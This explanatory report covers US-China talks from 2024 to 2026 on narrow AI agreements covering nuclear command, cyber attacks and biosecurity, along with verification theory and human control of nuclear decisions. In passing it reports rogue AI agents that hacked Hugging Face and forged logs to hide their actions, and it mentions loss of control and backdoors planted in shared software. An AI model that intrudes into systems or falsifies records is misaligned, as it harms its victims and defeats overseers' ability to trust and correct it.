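# Narrow AI agreements on nuclear command, biosecurity and cyber capabilities as a first step toward wider governance

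## What narrow AI agreements are and what has been agreed so far

A narrow AI agreement is an agreement between states that covers only one specific use or danger of AI. The clearest example is from November 2024, when the presidents of the United States and China affirmed in a single sentence that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Most proposals for such agreements concern AI in nuclear command, AI help with designing pathogens, or AI-driven cyber attacks. Supporters hope that governments that disagree too much to write common rules for AI as a whole could still reach an agreement on one of these dangers, and perhaps build on it.

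The United States and China are the main case because they lead in AI and their officials have discussed it, on and off, since May 2024. Those talks have produced less text than the headlines suggest. Much of what people take the two sides to have agreed comes from American officials speaking on television, so it matters which side put what in writing.

### Forms an agreement can take

A narrow agreement covers a limited subject, but it can bind its parties firmly or loosely. Arms control treaties are among the firmest. They are binding texts in which states limit or give up weapons, usually with some way to check compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each other's inspectors watch.

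A confidence-building measure is a much less demanding, voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. The usual example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without either side giving up any warheads for it.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave. It may be unwritten, and it holds as long as states mostly keep to it. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have never joined a treaty that forbids it outright. A state can also adopt a unilateral policy without any other state's agreement. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and a later president could have reversed the decision alone.

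Real cases can fall between these categories or belong to more than one. When two leaders make the same statement at a meeting, as in 2024, the result is more than a norm but much less than a treaty. A hotline for AI accidents is a confidence-building measure, and whether it is also narrow depends on which accidents the two sides intend it to cover.

### The three domains

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Satellites and radars detect a launch, officers judge whether the warning is real, a leader decides how to respond, and communication links carry the order to submarines, silos and bomber crews. States could use AI at any of these steps.

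The main treaty in biology is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins except for peaceful purposes, and it also bans the means of delivering them as weapons. The United States and China both belong to it. It has no verification system, so its parties have no agreed way to check that others are complying. Its drafters were mainly concerned with governments' weapons programmes, whereas much of the worry about AI is that an AI system could help a small group or one person make a pathogen.

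A cyber operation uses computer code to get into someone else's computers or networks to spy, steal, disrupt or destroy. States run such operations all the time, mostly for espionage, and seldom admit to them. Identifying who carried one out, called attribution, can take months and often depends on evidence that governments keep secret. AI systems that find and exploit software flaws by themselves make these operations faster and cheaper.

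### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a later newsletter article from Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with support from technical agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation.

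Each side then published its own official summary of the meeting. The Americans called the talks candid and constructive, and the Chinese called them in-depth, professional and constructive. Both acknowledged that AI brings opportunities and risks and that the world needs some governance of it. They issued no joint statement and announced no project or rule. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI sector. Geopolitechs thought the meeting mostly served to prepare for further talks, which seems fair.

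Six months later, on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They met in Lima, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China had not said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report from the American broadcaster NPR. The White House said both sides had affirmed the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was an important first step for two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

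The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning systems and advice that feed into it. Biden had only two months left in office, and Xi spent part of the same meeting attacking American export controls. Even so, it identifies one use of AI and who must be in charge of it, and the two governments have published nothing as specific since.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his government was lukewarm about restarting the AI dialogue. According to Geopolitechs, the real negotiations on AI were about chips and computing power. In mid-May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017.

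The White House's fact sheet on that visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef licences, soybeans, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

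The formal announcement came from China a few days later. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a reporter who asked about AI that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on the subject and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had not announced one.

American officials had described it on television, though, in different terms. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and that he wanted some even though they were hard to put in place while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of the most powerful models. Neither man described a finished agreement.

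Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, linked some of the sudden momentum to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities that the American company Anthropic had released only in limited form. Beijing at first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out, but then began to worry that its own telecom networks and infrastructure were vulnerable. Paul Triolo, another contributor, saw concern in both capitals about cyber attacks, biosecurity and loss of control. Cyber attacks and loss of control have since appeared in accounts of the official agenda, but biosecurity has not.

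### New York and Washington, September 2026

That agenda leaked in early September. Citing people briefed on the planning, Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyber attacks. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to police themselves and share information. Washington had a new reason to raise these issues, because in July nearly 700 rogue AI agents built on OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. General rules for AI had little support in the same week. At a meeting of G20 countries, China signed the Carolina Principles, which are meant to discourage AI-specific regulation. The American hosts were also urging countries to avoid such regulation.

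The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a longer trade negotiation. The official account changed several times over the next six days, and the order of events helps in judging what came later in Shenzhen.

That day, Bessent told reporters that the United States "has proposed" a mechanism for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Chinese delegation did not speak to the press, according to the AFP report in eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that the teams had discussed AI, in one line at the end of a trade story, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

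By 21 September, Bessent was describing the proposal as an agreement. Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) relayed his statement to CNBC that both sides had accepted a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* reports that when a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September, Guo pointed to the releases China had already published and suggested asking the responsible department. The same day, a commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed that a first dialogue on AI had taken place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism but did not mention the hotline, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

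The White House confirmed the agreement after Xi's state visit to Washington, in a list of results released late on 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's summary for Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries would create a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China published the same two commitments hours later, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also put the next round in November.

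The two texts match on substance but differ over what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually use that term for a system far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses it for AI generally. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesperson said that China respects the American wording, but kept using "artificial intelligence". The matter is small, but the reply, read closely, is a polite way of not agreeing and does not support the White House's claim of an agreement.

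China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication between their militaries (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The memorandum concerns military crises in general and is separate from the AI channel. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would tell the other.

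The Chinese side seems to have noticed the same gap. After speaking to people close to the negotiations, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state media, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a list of what the November round should settle. The list starts with a shared way of classifying risks, because the two sides had not yet agreed on what counts as a major risk. It then adds rules for reporting incidents, such as a model slipping out of control, with deadlines and some consequence for ignoring them.

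### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set fairly high expectations for Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Six days later, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips.

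The leaders met on 19 November, again alongside an APEC summit. According to China's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was one leader's statement of what should happen. The agreement recorded in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout does not mention military uses of AI or include any remark by Trump on AI.

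Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the interview.

Bessent made a much larger claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the same interview, he described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A rule covering every military decision would apply even to a drone choosing a target, whereas a rule covering only major operations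 would not, and would need a definition of "major".

China's readout confirms neither version. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, and it would be strange for a Treasury Secretary to invent the pledge outright. There is also some reason to wait for confirmation, since in September China confirmed the hotline within a week of Bessent announcing it. But in November China had already published its account of the meeting, without the pledge, when Bessent went on television. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. For now, the Shenzhen pledge is best treated as an American official's description of a conversation.

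It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue happened. Both governments had promised one, and Bessent had said it would be in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on 24 November by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, had a photo caption that still gave November as the date of the next dialogue, though the caption may just repeat the September announcement. Officials may well have met on the margins of the summit, but the official and wire accounts do not establish that they did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

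### What the record lacks

Two and a half years of talks have produced no binding text on AI. The only records are the summaries each government wrote separately and remarks to reporters. The memorandum on military crisis communication would at least be a signed document, but it is not about AI. Foreign ministry and security officials ran the dialogue in 2024, but in 2026 it is part of the trade consultations, under Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng. That gives it senior attention, but a collapse of the trade truce would probably end the AI talks too.

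The two governments have published almost none of the definitions an agreement would need, including those of "incident", "human control" and "major military action", and they use different names for the technology. The subjects they address have broadened since 2024. Lima dealt with one decision about one kind of weapon, while the 2026 dialogue and incident channel cover AI in general. Only Lima clearly meets the definition of a narrow agreement. Bessent's Shenzhen pledge, if China confirms it, would extend the idea behind Lima from nuclear weapons to military force in general.

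Neither government has published any means of verification. The incident channel can be of some use without verification, since a hotline only has to work when someone uses it. A promise about human control is harder to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program made a decision inside another country's command system.

The published commitments contain nothing on biology, including pathogens, the sale of custom-made DNA and the BWC. The nearest thing is Bessent's remark in May about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which could cover bioterrorists as well as hackers. The two governments can be specific about dangerous materials. In its September statement, for example, the White House welcomed new Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl.

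## Why rivals might agree on one danger but not on AI as a whole

The argument for narrow agreements makes four claims about the danger that two rivals want to control:

1. Both sides would lose from the outcome they want to prevent.
2. Neither side gains much by keeping the option for itself.
3. Negotiators can describe the banned act clearly.
4. Each side can notice a breach in time to respond.

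The Lima statement on nuclear weapons meets all of these conditions fairly well, except that a breach would be hard to notice. AI as a whole does badly on most of them, because both governments expect it to make them richer and stronger, and because the same models can write office software and plan military operations. Not all of the conditions have to hold, though. If a government has little reason to break a promise, its rival can accept poor verification, and much of arms control theory is about how far one can make up for the other.

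### A loss that both sides share

A nuclear war started by a software fault would be a catastrophe for both rivals, and so would an engineered pandemic. Governments have helped their enemies before to reduce a shared danger. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recall in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

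Hacking fits less well because only the victim loses when one country breaks into the other's power grid. Both governments lose when a third party does the hacking, such as a criminal group or the rogue agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so an agreement aimed at third parties should be easier to reach than one that limits what the two governments do to each other.

Shared fear is also only one reason to sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three purposes, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that governments have usually pursued several at once. During the Cold War, for example, the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A proposal to prevent a shared disaster can therefore also be an attempt to hold the other side back, and the other side knows this. Beijing at first suspected that the alarm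 about Mythos might be a pretext for shutting China out. A narrow proposal should arouse less of this suspicion because it has less effect on the overall balance of power.

Some scholars object that the shared loss extends to advanced AI in general, which would weaken the case for starting with a narrow agreement. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, but Katzke and Futerman argue that, under the same assumptions, a race makes both great-power war and loss of control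 over the AI more likely. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that both held back than win the race, and races only because it fears that the other will.

If the two governments saw AI competition as a trust dilemma, the difference between one danger and AI as a whole would mostly disappear. It is hard to tell from their behaviour whether they do. American export controls on chips look like an attempt to win, but a government in a trust dilemma would also race until it was convinced that the other side had stopped. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the answer depends on whether a lead would be lasting and decisive. If neither side expects a small lead to last, both can gain from warning each other about large training runs. If a large enough lead is permanent and decisive, the leader has no reason to accept monitoring, even if the country behind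 would welcome it.

### An option that neither side wants

Governments are most willing to give up things they did not plan to do. They have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon by itself, according to Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania that began a project on AI and nuclear risk in 2026. A leader who let a program make that decision would give up the most important power of the office. Both states are less willing to give up hacking tools because they use them all the time.

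A state may prefer to wait because an option with little use today may be useful later. Perry World House lists this desire to stay flexible among the obstacles to agreement, citing *The Opacity Trap* (2026), an article by the political scientist Justin Key Canfil on why states wait to govern new technologies. Canfil's working paper *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026) describes how this delay happens. States keep a new technology secret so that others cannot copy it, but the secrecy also makes it hard for anyone to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leader learns that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. A leader will want controls early only if it is unusually far-sighted and suspects that its lead will be short. Canfil supports this with a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and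 data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

The theory suggests that Washington would be most interested in limits when it thinks China is about to catch up, which is also when China would have least reason to accept them. The theory is harder to apply to AI because weather weapons were secret government projects, whereas anyone can test an AI model that a company has released. The rivals therefore know more about each other's progress than the leaders in Canfil's account did, though they know much less about models that companies have not released.

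Perry World House argues that people often overstate these obstacles. It says that armed forces absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that this matters more than how fast AI advances. It also says that private companies can help as well as complicate matters, because their standards and testing practices are already partly public and governments can refer to them. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Both could be right about different dangers, because a military command will take years to rebuild its procedures around AI, while a criminal can use a new model to look for software flaws on the day it comes out.

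### A ban that negotiators can write down

Rivals may find it easier to agree on a ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch than on a ban on "dangerous AI", because the first covers a specific act, while the second would need a list of dangerous systems that changed every few months. Peczeli (2024) recommends that governments allow competition in new technologies to continue but constrain the most destabilising applications. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, also sees potential for prohibiting or regulating specific military uses of AI.

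The precedents CNAS gives are mixed. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far, but attempts to restrain unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of cities from the air did not last in war. States broke those limits because they thought doing so would help them win, even though the acts were not especially hard to describe. Clear wording is therefore not enough when the temptation to break a limit is strong.

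Wording also causes problems. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Lima agreement as a commitment both to keep human control over nuclear use and to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems, but the published sentence contains only the first part. Two rival militaries could also read the same sentence differently.

Describing an act on paper is easier than recognising it from outside. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, sort technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else the inspectors will see while they are looking. The combinations lead to quite different prospects:

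| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in silos: few obstacles | Warships: states can limit them if inspections are restricted or unnecessary |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can accept them | Cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: agreements mostly fail |

Whether civilian and military uses look alike is a separate question from how much else an inspection would reveal, as nuclear technology shows. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so an inspector has to go inside. But nuclear plants are isolated from most other activity, and an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Biotechnology plants present both problems. As Daley notes, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may be full of valuable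 commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same difficult category as cyber weapons, in which military systems look like civilian ones and the technology is used almost everywhere. They did not include AI among the 24 technologies they compared, so this is a forecast. If it is right, they suggest, states should try to regulate behaviour, whose effects others can see, rather than possession of the technology. But a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

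Most narrow proposals follow this advice in some form, but the drawback is much worse for some dangers than for others. After a disruptive cyber attack, the victim can still retaliate if it can work out who was responsible. Learning that a machine had ordered a nuclear launch, or that someone had used AI to design a pathogen, would be of little use once the missiles were in the air or the disease was spreading.

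### The price of inspection

To catch a breach earlier, a state usually has to look inside its rival's facilities. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why this so often prevents agreement. They ask why states refuse to let rivals inspect whatever they like, since doing so would remove the fear of secret cheating that is usually given as the reason agreements fail.

In one model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches it. The watching state must have a good enough chance of detecting the work, or the first state will cheat. But inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. If they learn too much, the watching state will gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that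 it becomes unsafe. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe, no level of inspection will work.

Sometimes spies and satellites are enough, and nobody has to admit inspectors. In slightly simplified notation, Coe and Vaynman show that this kind of agreement is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present, λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of the work. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected.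 A weaker temptation makes up for a lower chance of detection, so a promise that hardly anyone wants to break needs little monitoring.

The model also implies that the two sides could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. With good enough monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. In the model, agreements fail because inspections also reveal other information.

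Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. The theory also fits cases where agreement was possible. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, because limits on those would have required inspections.

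Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but fear of inspectors did not necessarily cause all of that arming.

A limit on AI training would run into the same problem. Large clusters of chips are easier to find than software because they need buildings, power and cooling. But to check what a cluster is doing, a monitor might ask for records of the chips, the network traffic and the work being run. Daley points out that these records would also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

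*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because the information that reassures one side can also harm the other. Daley describes how this could create a cycle with AI. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the fear of espionage worse. The proposed remedy is to design monitoring so that information about compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

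Governments decide partly on political grounds how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no scientific finding showed that three inspections were too few and seven were enough.

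There are many technical proposals for verifying limits on AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, and Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. The political side is less developed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one analysis indicating that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, but it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what should happen after either detects a violation.

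Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) think verification requires both sides to trust each other while feeling very vulnerable. In their view, these conditions coexisted in the late Cold War but no longer do. Coe and Vaynman seem to say instead that sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary. But their model still requires a kind of trust, because the inspected state has to believe that the other side will not exploit what its inspectors learn.

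Inspections to verify the Lima promise are almost inconceivable. Nuclear command systems are among each country's most closely guarded secrets, and anyone who could confirm that a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons would probably also learn how to disrupt the system.

### Research that rivals could do together

Each side would distrust a monitoring tool that the other had built alone, which is one reason to develop such tools jointly. But joint work carries its own dangers. Bucknall and colleagues considered four of them: the research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden way into shared software. They assessed four areas of safety research against these dangers. The result is two groups rather than a full ranking:

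| Area | How hard to share | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Less hard | Mostly concerns facts already known to the parties, but may expose chip designs or allow hidden backdoors |
| Protocols and best practices | Less hard | Mostly records shared knowledge, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | Harder | Useful for many other purposes and open to tampering |
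| Evaluations of what models can do | Harder | Good tests can reveal how to get more out of a model, and some involve secrets |

Evaluations can be a concern even though testing a model does not change it, because the methods testers use to bring out a model's full abilities can also be useful outside testing. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some systems.

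These are the judgements of a group of specialists, not measurements, and they compare the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. The risks also vary within each area. A joint test for false or biased statements would reveal very little, whereas joint work on verification hardware could require each side to disclose how its chips work.

Still, the grouping is useful for judging the current US-China agenda. The two countries need a common definition of an AI incident for their new channel. That definition is a protocol, so it belongs to the easier group. Bessent also expected Shenzhen to produce an exchange of practices for testing advanced models, which could be harder if it covered methods for finding dangerous abilities as well as general procedure.

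### A worked example

A simple game shows how temptation and detection interact. Two states have promised not to use some AI capability. In each round, both get R = 3 if they keep the promise and P = 1 if they both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round of this prisoner's dilemma, a state scores higher by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

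Repeating the game can change that. Suppose that a state which discovers a breach retaliates by breaking the promise in every later round, and that the discovery takes k rounds. The cheater then gets T for k rounds and P forever after, while an honest state gets R throughout. As before, δ is the weight on the next round, between 0 and 1. Averaged over time with those weights, cheating is worth T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k per round and honesty is worth R. Honesty is at least as good when

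δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The table gives the lowest δ at which the promise holds. It also covers a second case, in which cheating yields only 3.2.

| Payoff from cheating (T) | Rounds before retaliation (k) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 3.2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 3.2 | 4 | 0.55 |

When the payoff from cheating is 3.2, a promise that takes four rounds to check is nearly as secure as one that takes one round to check when the payoff is 5. For a fairly patient state (δ = 0.9), the promise holds with a detection delay of up to 22 rounds at the lower payoff, but only six at the higher one. A government that expects the AI race to end in a couple of years would put much less weight on the future, so it would need faster detection.

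The game's assumption of permanent retaliation is generous. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is typically reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Such hesitation has the same effect in the game as slow detection. If a state notices a breach after one round but takes three more to respond, k is 4.

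Forgiving a breach quickly also weakens deterrence. Suppose a state detects a breach after one round, retaliates for only one round and then returns to cooperation. With T = 5, this does not deter a state that values the future even slightly less than the present. With T = 3.2, it deters any state whose δ is at least 0.1. An agreement can therefore hold despite weak enforcement or poor monitoring if cheating gains little.

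The game omits cases where a single breach is decisive. If cheating brought a permanent military lead, later retaliation would not undo it. The game also omits false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

It also overstates the value of the low-temptation promise. By setting P at 1, it assumes that both states would use the capability without an agreement, so the promise is worth two points a round to each. In practice, the temptation is often low because neither state wanted the capability, so both would have held back anyway and the promise changes very little. The Lima statement may well be a promise of this kind. A limit on hacking tools or large training runs would restrain the two countries far more, but it would also give them much stronger reasons to cheat, so it would need the kind of inspection that rivals have seldom accepted.

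## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could keep that promise and still let AI do most of the work leading up to a launch.

Almost every word of the statement is open to interpretation or limits its scope. Affirming a need is weaker than committing to meet it. "Maintain" implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything. "Human" could mean a president or a lieutenant. "Control" could mean that a person must approve a launch, or only that a person could stop one. "The decision" covers the choice but not the information and advice behind it. "To use" leaves out decisions to put forces on alert or to stop a nuclear exchange that has begun. "Nuclear weapons" leaves out conventional attacks on the other side's nuclear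 forces, which could also start a nuclear war.

### From sensor to launch order

Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, describes nuclear use in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as the end of a process that can last weeks or only minutes, though people often picture it as a single choice by a head of state. US doctrine divides the process into five functions, of which only the fourth is clearly a "decision to use": managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out.

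In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch weapons, but he was the person who mattered most in the incident. A state could replace an officer in that post with software and still comply with the Lima sentence, because early warning counts as monitoring rather than as part of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

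Intelligence analysis is harder to isolate because much of it happens outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan worries that AI output from ordinary surveillance networks, conventional weapons and office software could reach people making nuclear decisions without being identified as AI-generated. He wants American officials to at least disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

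Commanders do most nuclear targeting in advance. In the United States, Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and other commands nominate, vet and select the targets. AI could help them find mobile launchers, match weapons to targets, or draft the list of options that a leader sees in a crisis. Software that only routes the leader's order to the crews does not affect the decision, but software that could change the order, or send one that nobody gave, would.

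Britain, France and the United States had used broader language two years before Lima. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The two texts compare as follows:

| Step | What AI could do | Lima, 2024 | Three-country paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
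| Early warning | Merge sensor data and report an attack | Open | Covered if critical |
| Intelligence analysis | Sort images and estimate a rival's intentions | Open | Covered if critical |
| Targeting | Track launchers and assign weapons | Open | Covered if critical |
| Menu of options | Draft and rank possible strikes | Open | Covered if critical |
| Choice to launch | Select a strike | Covered | Covered |
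| Transmission and launch | Route the order and release the weapon | Unclear | Covered if critical |

The older wording is plainly better, but each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean only a minor role.

### In the loop, on the loop

Specialists usually describe human control in terms of whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve the next step, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless a person intervenes.

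Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea from the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which states have discussed at the UN since 2014. It requires that the person approving or vetoing an action have enough information, time and authority to make a real choice. According to a 2024 UN summary of those discussions, operators should be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's targets and where and how long it is used, change its mission, and switch it off.

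These are common usages rather than agreed definitions. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states use the terms differently and seldom explain what they mean. Russia rejects any discussion of "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. Britain says that human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

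The United States describes human control differently for conventional and nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the directive, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop" because the word suggests that someone watches a weapon from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible. The phrase "human in the loop" does appear in American policy on nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026) points out in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that this difference could cause trouble with platforms that carry both kinds of warhead. Chinese officers watching an American bomber could not tell which standard applied to it.

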